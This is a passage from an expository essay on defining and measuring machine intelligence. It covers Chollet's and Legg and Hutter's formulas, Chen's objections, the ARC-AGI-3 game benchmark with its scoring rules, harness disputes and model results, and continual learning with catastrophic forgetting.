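| Generalization difficulty, *GD* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.083 | 0.6 |
| Probability of reaching the pass mark | 1 | 0.9 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.067 | 0.432 |

*Invented figures for two systems learning one game.*

System A is the better player and always reaches the pass mark, but B scores more than six times as high on intelligence. A's developers gave it most of the strategy in advance. A had only 200 bits left to learn, but it used 400 bits' worth of experience because it did not learn everything the first time.

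The totals of priors and experience are similar (1.2 and 1.0), so most of B's advantage comes from generalization difficulty. Whatever shortens the solution before practice also shortens what remains after it, so *GD* cannot be much more than 1 − *P*. Priors therefore lower the score twice, by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator. A system with the entire solution built in has priors of 1 and a generalization difficulty of about 0, so it scores about 0 however well it plays. In Chollet's framework, the claim that nothing is intelligent unless it can learn is therefore true by definition, so the formula cannot be evidence for it.

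Fast learning doesn't guarantee a high score either. If the shortest program that handles the practice situations also passes the test, *GD* is zero, and even a learner that masters the task instantly gets no credit. Memorizing a list and then reciting it is a task of this kind, and crossing out vowels in Woodrow's experiment probably comes close. A curriculum that covers every possible case has the same effect, because it leaves nothing to generalize. Chollet's measure therefore differs from the learning rates that psychologists fit to practice records.

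### Why nobody can compute the score

To find a string's exact algorithmic complexity, one must find a program that prints it and rule out every shorter program. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time, others run for ever, and no general method can distinguish the two. Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but doesn't show how far below that bound the true value lies. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function can estimate algorithmic complexity to within a fixed margin of error for all strings.

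Gurevich also objects that the results depend on the programming language. Complexities in two languages differ by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Theorists usually ignore this constant because it matters little for very long strings, but it can greatly change Chollet's results because he divides one complexity by another. Suppose a task's generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

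Gurevich accepts that agreeing on one language with as little built into it as possible would solve this problem in principle. But he thinks the mathematics is unnecessary and serves Chollet mainly as inspiration. He accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet had already said that he did not consider his definition the only true one and that he wanted it to be useful for research.

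The formula is useful mainly as a guide to fair comparison. Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar priors, giving them the same tasks, setting a pass mark they can all reach, and finding out which needs the least experience to reach it. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles, with this approach in mind, and its successor ARC-AGI-3 applies the idea to unfamiliar games.

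### Universal intelligence

Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had turned their own verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula with no term for learning. They describe an agent that repeatedly receives an observation and a reward from an environment and then chooses an action. The environment may be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

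Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all such environments *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *μ*, the same quantity that Chollet calls *H*. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.

Learning raises an agent's score because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose two environments are equally complex and last ten rounds. One gives a reward of 0.1 each time the agent pulls the left lever, and the other gives 0.1 for the right lever. An agent that always pulls left scores 1.0 in the first and nothing in the second. An agent that starts with the left lever and switches if it gets no reward scores 1.0 in the first and 0.9 in the second. With equal weights, the agent that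 learns has almost twice the total score.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. They also describe a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. A player who says "yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth an intelligent player will say "yes" without hesitation, unaware that this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter average over many environments because they want to reward choices that are likely to succeed given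 what the agent knows.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor seems stronger as advice to an agent than as a way of weighting a test. An agent may be wise to try simple explanations first, but that does not mean success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one, such as a hospital.

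Legg and Hutter's measure needs no human baseline. An IQ score ranks a person within a population, and they reject such a scale for machines because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. The agent being tested doesn't need to understand instructions either, since it can judge how well it is doing from the reward, much as an animal in training does from food. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, as in animal research, the tester cannot easily tell whether the agent failed to solve the problem or failed to discover what the problem was.

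The measure also makes no deduction for priors, so System A would outscore System B in the card game above. The main protection against high scores that come from built-in knowledge is the enormous range of environments, which no developer could prepare for one by one. This protection is incomplete because the weights add up to a finite total, and a finite list of environments accounts for almost all of it. But even an agent with a prepared strategy for every environment on the list would have to work out from experience which one it was facing.

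Nobody can compute this score exactly either, because it depends on algorithmic complexity and adds up results from infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as "only asymptotically computable", so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Gurevich's point about languages also applies, since a language with a single short command for chess would make chess one of the most heavily weighted environments.

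### Objections to measuring learning efficiency

Chen's observation that children learn better than adults is a problem for Chollet's formula, because allowing for priors increases the child's advantage. An adult learning a new language already has a knowledge of grammar that a small child lacks. If both reach the same level with the same amount of practice, the child gets the higher score.

A defender can reply that the formula averages over many tasks. Children may learn some things faster, but adults are probably faster when the learner has to find a rule by reasoning, so the average could favour either. Adults would gain still more from tasks that small children cannot learn at all, such as calculus, but Chollet's rule for fair comparisons excludes these because every learner must be able to reach the pass mark. A defender can instead accept the conclusion. Psychologists distinguish fluid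 intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. Legg and Hutter note that an adolescent may equal an adult in fluid intelligence while having less crystallized intelligence. If Chollet's formula measures fluid intelligence, a high score for a child is no contradiction. This reply is consistent, but most people would call a competent adult more intelligent than a six-year-old.

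Chen also argues that learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning, but Chollet's formula uses the total experience a learner needs to reach the pass mark, whatever the shape of the learning curve. The choice of pass mark can therefore decide which learner counts as more efficient. In the earlier example, Anna reaches 70 points within two hours and Ben needs ten. But if each continues at their later rate, Ben reaches 90 after about 14 hours and Anna after 26. (The formula would also treat Anna's better start as priors, which count against her.) Chollet calls the pass mark subjective, and suggests using a human expert's level when comparing people with machines.

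Legg and Hutter face the same difficulty in another form, as their example of the two programs choosing 0 or 1 showed. They limit each environment's total reward to 1, so they need no general rule about patience, because each environment determines how much early and late rewards are worth. This avoids an arbitrary pass mark, but it hides the choice of how to weigh those rewards inside the environments.

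Chen's most general objection is that "learning" means different things in people and machines. Most AI systems learn from data somebody has prepared, while people often learn without anyone telling them the right answer. The formula largely avoids this objection because it refers only to the information a learner receives and the skill that results, so it applies equally to learning from labelled examples and from rewards. It also addresses Chen's worry about machines that absorb data quickly, because it has no term for time. Other things being equal, a machine that needs more relevant information than a person to reach the same skill scores lower. Chen presents the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet mentions unlimited data as a way of cheating.

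Part of the objection still holds. The learner is obvious when a person is tested, but with a machine it could be the training algorithm or the trained network, and these may have very different scores. Chen also points out that many real problems have no agreed answer, so there is nothing to set a pass mark against.

### Evolution and the choice of human tasks

A child who learns to catch a ball in an afternoon has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If all that history counts as experience, the child learns much less efficiently than it appears to, and a machine that needs a great deal of training may not be so far behind.

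Chollet counts knowledge supplied by evolution as part of a learner's priors. He relies on the theory of core knowledge, which holds that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. Evolution can pass on only information that affects survival and stays true for a very long time, so he expects these priors to be few and largely shared by people and other primates. The formula includes the knowledge a learner has at the start, but not how many ancestors died as that knowledge evolved. A newborn's score is therefore lower the more useful knowledge its genes provide.

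This rule is consistent, and it would also count a machine's earlier training as priors if the test begins after that training. Starting the test later doesn't remove knowledge from the calculation, because priors and experience are both in the denominator. But it can change the score, because everything in the initial system reduces generalization difficulty, whereas practice reduces it only through the shortest program that fits the practice situations, which may leave out much of what the learner saw.

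Applying the rule to people is harder. Chollet admits that psychologists have not established exactly which priors people are born with. He also says that testers should correct only for innate knowledge and not for innate ways of learning, because these are the intelligence they are trying to measure. He concedes that the boundary is partly subjective. For example, the brain's machinery for navigation could count as knowledge about space or as a specialized way of learning. A maze test would be biased against machines if it counts as knowledge, but fair to them if it counts as a way of learning.

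The scope of tasks is another human choice. Chollet defends it by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight. A measure of intelligence therefore has to favour some problems over others. He argues that human intelligence is specialized too, much as a fit human body can cope with mountains and lakes but not with the surface of Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He concludes that, for now, researchers can usefully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to people.

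Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid a scale based on human tasks because it gives no credit for abilities that people neither have nor value, so a very capable but alien system could get a low score. Their formula gets around the theorem by giving simple environments more weight, which is also a choice, though not one that refers to people. If the purpose is to compare machines with people, Chollet's choice seems better, because a comparison needs tasks that both can do. A machine could still score higher than any person by learning the same tasks from less experience, but the score would describe only how well it learns things that people can learn too.

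### Intelligence as prediction

Chen would replace learning efficiency with the "ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He includes both slow, deliberate forecasts and the instant kind that makes a person jump out of the way of a truck. He requires the benefit because otherwise a weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent, and so would someone who foresees rain but leaves the umbrella at home. On this account, learning is the process of improving a system's predictions, and learning efficiency is how quickly they improve.

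The definition has the advantage that testers can check many predictions directly. To compare people with robots that do laundry, Chen suggests a simulated world in which each decides when to hang out the washing, and the tester records their forecasts and how wet the clothes end up. Benefit is the weak part of the definition, because observers may disagree about what benefits an animal or a person, and it is unclear what would benefit a machine at all. Chen concludes that current AI systems lack the ability to benefit and cannot count as truly intelligent, but this follows from how he defines benefit, not from any test of what they can do. He also counts any gain in predictive accuracy as a gain in intelligence, even in a single field. By this definition, a developer could make a system more intelligent just by giving it more data, which Chollet designed his formula to prevent.

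## ARC-AGI-3: learning efficiency measured in unfamiliar games

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, but testers can estimate learning efficiency by counting moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. An AI system's score depends on how many moves it takes to finish them, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the games in March 2026, when the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. By September, one system was finishing most levels in fewer moves than the median human player.

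### Two earlier sets of puzzles

The original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, date from 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers helps little. Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) the best scores were only about 34 percent.

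In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent. With 172 times as much computation, it reached 87.5 percent. The extra computation went into sampling, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 1,024 samples for this setting and 6 for the lower-compute one. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's comment that earlier models had taken four years to get from 0 to 5 percent.

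ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. eWeek reported that the human panel averaged 60 percent and OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1 percent. GPT-5 later scored 9.9 percent, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent.

ARC Prize doubts that better reasoning explains all of this. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the new games, reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6 in its reasoning on an ARC puzzle. ARC uses those codes, but the prompt didn't include them. Gemini had evidently seen ARC material in training,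 though it is unclear how much that helped.

Games that differ from anything public are harder to prepare for. Games also make it possible to count a solver's experience, because a player has to act to get information, whereas a grid puzzle gives every solver the same examples at the start.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Players are told which controls the current game uses, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. Nothing changes on the screen until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. One game, for example, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and a newcomer has to experiment to find out which shapes matter and how to finish. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine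 what players learned in earlier ones.

The designers wanted the games to require only the core knowledge that Chollet attributes to everyone, so they left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions like green for "go". To check that each game was new, they treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test is a practical use of the program lengths in Chollet's formula. A player pressing keys at random should succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the opening levels.

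An action is any input that affects the game's state. Reasoning and tool use inside the model don't count, so a machine could work on its next move for an hour and use only one action.

Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The public games are easier, so scores on them are not comparable with official scores.

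### How people set the baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public (458 according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*) on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, and ARC Prize asked them to finish after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

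ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Humans score 100%," meaning that each game could be finished by somebody, though a typical person would not finish them all. ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games list 342 plays, of which only 145, or 42 percent, ended with every level complete. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same kind of records that the average tester scored 48 percent. A machine with that score on the public games would be about as good as the average tester, but would appear to be far below the "human" score of 100 percent.

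### How ARC Prize scores a level

For each level that a machine completes, the score is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the machine used. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that also takes 10 scores 100 percent, and one that takes 20 scores 25 percent. A machine that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01, or 1 percent. Without the squaring it would get 10 percent, which ARC Prize considers too generous to a system that tries everything until something works. In an official test this machine would actually get nothing. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a machine that has used five times the baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4 percent.

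Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. A level can earn at most 115 percent, and a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the machine completed. The total score is the average over all games. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score |
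|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (cap) |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 8.05 out of a possible 15, so the machine gets 53.7 percent for the game. Even perfect scores on the first four levels would have given it only 10 out of 15, or 66.7 percent.

The scoring rules were stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described a baseline set by the second-best of ten players and a cap of 100 percent per level. ARC Prize changed both in April, after finding a level where an unlucky early choice made the best result impossible and noticing that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100.

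ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline for each level at the "upper median" of the players who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-best player's action count, and if only two did, it is the second-best player's. ARC Prize estimated that the April changes added half a percentage point to scores, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 14, a machine that takes 14 scores 51 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one.

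### What the cap does to a superhuman score

A cap near human level prevents one lucky level from outweighing a whole game of bad play. If people need 20 actions and a machine happens to find a way to finish in 2, the ratio is 10 and its square is 100. But the cap also hides how far a machine surpasses people. When the baseline is 100 actions, a machine that takes 90 gets the same capped score as one that takes 20. The cap is 115 percent in the text of *ARC-AGI-3* and in the current rules, although the paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 percent. The extra 15 percent can only make up for a weaker level elsewhere, because no game score can exceed 100 percent.

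To rank two systems that both far exceed human performance, a tester therefore has to compare the number of actions each one took. A machine can also score 100 percent without matching people on every level, contrary to ARC Prize's claim, because better play on one level can offset slightly inefficient play on another.

### Scores from March to September 2026

The best official score in March was 0.37 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April version of ARC Prize's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 percent. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July.

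OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model can see, remember and use. ARC Prize has apparently published neither a higher score nor a successor to the benchmark since then.

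ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's improvement to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, since it developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Some evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

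A player who knows the rules before the first move hasn't learned them from the game, so this would be evidence of strong priors rather than fast learning. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC score suggested. Only detailed results from many more unfamiliar games would show how much of the improvement came from preparation.

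### The dispute over memory

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent puzzled OpenAI, so its researchers looked at how the official harness handled the model's memory. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves and the model's brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

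OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the harder semi-private games, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable, though some coverage compared them.

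The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported Chollet's answer that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark are not. ARC Prize now publishes two results. One uses the Standard harness, which treats all models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes itself. The other uses the Provider Adapter harness, which relies on the memory features that the developer built for its own model. Astra's scores on the semi-private games show how much the choice of harness matters.

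| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave a score of 98.6 percent, which was later changed to 99.9. Critics took the change as a sign that OpenAI had kept testing in search of a higher score. The table lists both figures, for different levels of effort. Choosing the best of six results makes a system look better, but even the lowest of these six is 96.7 percent.

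The choice of harness matters far more than the effort level. Astra did better at the lowest effort with its memory intact than at the highest effort relying on notes. It is above the human baseline at this kind of task if its retained reasoning counts as part of the learner, but still well below it if that reasoning counts as equipment.

The case for counting the retained reasoning as part of the learner is that people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. Human players don't have to write down whatever seems useful and forget the rest. Even H.M. could hold a thought for as long as he attended to it, whereas the July harness interrupted the model's thinking at every move. The retained reasoning also comes from the model itself during the game and contains no outside knowledge of how to play.

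ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what is worth writing down, and that models from different companies are comparable only under the same conditions. Another advantage is that examiners can read the notes. Astra wrote them in its own shorthand, noting for example that it should extend one mechanism to length 3 and then retract another to length 2. The retained reasoning, however, is hidden even from ARC Prize, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how Astra reached its best results.

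On balance, retained reasoning seems closer to memory than to equipment, so the higher score is the better guide to what Astra can learn within a game. The Standard score is still better for comparing companies' models.

### Harnesses that contain a strategy

ARC Prize has a stronger case against harnesses in which people supply a method of play. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one that let a model write programs to search its record of earlier moves. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without this harness and 97.1 percent with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could see the games and use the controls, and that a hand-built strategy doesn't carry over to unseen games.

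Only two of fourteen people finished BP35, but at least ten completed six levels or more, so difficulty alone doesn't explain a score of zero. The 97.1 percent on TR87 is harder to interpret because it's unclear whether the researchers had seen that game. ARC Prize doesn't list it among the three public games they worked on, but The Decoder called it a known environment. If they hadn't seen it, their harness helped on at least one new game, and the two results show that such help sometimes carries over to new games, but not reliably.

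*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method. The harness has a model write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The team reports 99 percent on the public games with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model's weights. ARC Prize has not verified this score, and the team used the stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly, then kept the better score.

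Teaching a model to test its hypotheses gives it no answers, but it does give it a method that someone else devised, like the instruction that only one of the two people adding columns received in the 1915 article. Astra needed less of this help. In one experiment ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, and it wrote its own programs for the maze game to find routes, fight guards and predict patrols. Whoever devised a method deserves the credit for it, regardless of where the software runs, so Astra's programs are evidence of its own ability, at least if it didn't learn to write them by training on similar games.

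### What a count of actions leaves out

Astra, run at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines.

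The count begins with the first move, so it excludes everything a system learned earlier. ARC Prize designs games that require little prior knowledge instead of adjusting scores for it, but a model may know much more than the games require. Astra's score could come from a system that works out each game from core knowledge alone or from one that has seen thousands of comparable games. Human players have also seen other games, but no one has established how the amount of their experience compares with a model's.

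The score also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and the 62.7 percent cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It adds that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, so anyone can take cost into account. Whether the score should include it depends on the question being asked. Cost matters a great deal to someone choosing between a person and a machine for a job, but prices change quickly and are a poor measure of how much evidence a learner needs.

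People also had little reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games within a limited time, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking. Some players did restart a level to finish it more efficiently, but people might use fewer actions if they were paid for each one they saved. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how they will be scored either, but models are under no time pressure. Astra used fewer actions than people did, but people may have used more than they needed.

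Finally, the total includes both actions spent learning a game and actions spent playing it. Suppose a person who already knows a level can finish it in 30 actions, the median newcomer takes 50, and a machine takes 35. The machine used 30 percent fewer actions than the newcomer. But it used only 5 more than the minimum, compared with the newcomer's 20, so by this measure it learned four times as efficiently. However, the newcomer may have understood the rules at once and spent the 20 extra actions on an inefficient route, in which case the machine is better at planning and no faster at learning. ARC Prize has estimates of the minimum for its games, so it could report the extra actions separately, but it would still need to find out what players used them for.

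### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can learn and reason roughly as broadly as people can. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the point at which AGI was created. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". Astra exceeded human learning efficiency by the foundation's own measure, but ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI".

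This is consistent with the full definition, which requires a system to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they advance only when the player moves. A system that fails them lacks some ability people have, but may still lack others if it passes. Live Science reports that Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although it did far better on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also believes that an AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent.

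The foundation held this position before it saw the result. ARC Prize (2025) was already planning a series of benchmarks that would shrink the gap between people and AI "towards zero", and its paper on the games, written months before Astra, calls the gap a moving target.

Critics can reply that ARC Prize was less cautious when the scores were low. It introduced its human data with "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the claim in its headline to the foundation. If the foundation treats low scores as proof that AGI is absent and high scores only as a reason to write a new test, no result could persuade it that AGI has arrived.

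The definition hasn't changed, so the charge of moving the goalposts is, strictly speaking, wrong. But the critics are right that the publicity encouraged people to think a high score meant more than it did. ARC Prize (2025) chooses tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard for AI, which implies that the gap will have closed when its designers can no longer find such tasks. That standard is fair as long as the tasks stay easy for people. But ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and few people could pass a test of either. Failing such a test would not show that a machine learns less efficiently than an ordinary person.

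## Language models that stop learning when training ends

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than the median human player, but playing the game doesn't change its weights. Unless somebody saves its notes, it has to work out the same rules again next time. Most language models likewise learn a great deal in training and adapt to what they read during a session, but lose that adaptation when the session ends. Dearborn and Woodrow, who held that intelligence requires a present capacity to learn, might not have called such a model intelligent, depending on which changes count as learning.

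### Where a language model can learn

In training, a program gives the model pieces of text, has it predict how each one continues, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Developers usually then train the model further on good answers and on problems with checkable results. After this training, the weights hold the grammar of many languages, many facts and many methods of solving problems.

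After training, a model can still improve through in-context learning. Its context is the material it is working from, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and its own reasoning. The model computes each new word from its weights and its context, so new material in the context can change what it does while the weights stay fixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in an essay on the future of AI (Patel, 2025). When he had a model draft an essay passage by passage, its first few suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model lost this grasp of his style when the session ended.

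A language model can lose information from a session before the session ends, when software compacts a long context into a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement that had been hard for him and the model to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

A model can retain what it learns in a session in two ways. Software can save notes and put them into the context of a later session, or developers can change the model's weights through further training. Continual learning is researchers' term for learning that continues after deployment and persists across sessions. Saving notes takes little computation, and people can read and correct them, but the model has to process them again in each session. Changing the weights would make the new knowledge part of the model, but it can also damage what the model learned earlier.

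### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, and a model with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the model predicts how many minutes late a bus will be:

delay = *w*<sub>rain</sub> × rain + *w*<sub>rush</sub> × rush

Here "rain" is 1 if it is raining and 0 if not, and "rush" is 1 during rush hour and 0 otherwise. Task A is to predict delays in the rain during rush hour, when buses run 10 minutes late. Task B is to predict delays in the rain outside rush hour, when they run 8 minutes late. Training changes whichever weights contributed to a wrong prediction, splitting the change equally if both did, until the prediction is right.

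| Stage | *w*<sub>rain</sub> | *w*<sub>rush</sub> | Prediction for A (correct: 10) | Prediction for B (correct: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After then training on B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| After alternating between A and B | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

*An invented model that learns two tasks.*

Training on B raises the rain weight from 5 to 8 but doesn't change the rush-hour weight, which has no effect on predictions for quiet times. The model now gets B right but is off by three minutes on A, which it used to get right. A rain weight of 8 and a rush-hour weight of 2 would give correct answers for both tasks, but the examples of B don't show that the rush-hour weight should fall.

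Alternating between the tasks finds the solution, because the error on A halves with every round. Initial training does roughly this by mixing examples of everything. Teaching a model one new thing a day would mean keeping a stock of old examples and training on them again each time. In a large model, the same weights also contribute to many tasks, so it is hard to predict what a change will damage.

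In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the computer scientist Khurram Javed explains that updating a whole model on a single example harms its previous knowledge. Companies avoid this by collecting a large batch of examples from many users and updating the model once. This is little help to someone who wants to teach their own copy, because one person provides only a single stream of examples.

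Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), calls forgetting "totally curable" in the same interview. He would give each weight its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it, and make most of the steps tiny. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, and training would determine which are useful. The bus model shows why he needs both changes. If the old weights can hardly move, the model won't forget task A, but it can hardly learn task B. If the model also has a third weight that applies only at quiet times, training can raise that weight to 3, so that the model predicts 5 + 3 = 8 for task B and still predicts 10 for task A.

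Sutton and Javed have an interest in the claim, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually. They hope to put the parts together over the next couple of years. Javed doubts that developers could start updating an existing model with these methods, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. If he is right, developers would have to train new models to use the methods, even if they work.

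### The case that something essential is missing

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the game program AlphaGo, argue that AI will have to learn mainly from its own interactions with the world. Language models mostly deal in short episodes, such as answering one question, and carry little or nothing from one to the next. People and animals live in a single stream of experience that lasts for years, and they correct themselves as they go. Silver and Sutton envisage AI systems that do the same, such as a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep for months and adjusts its advice based on the results.

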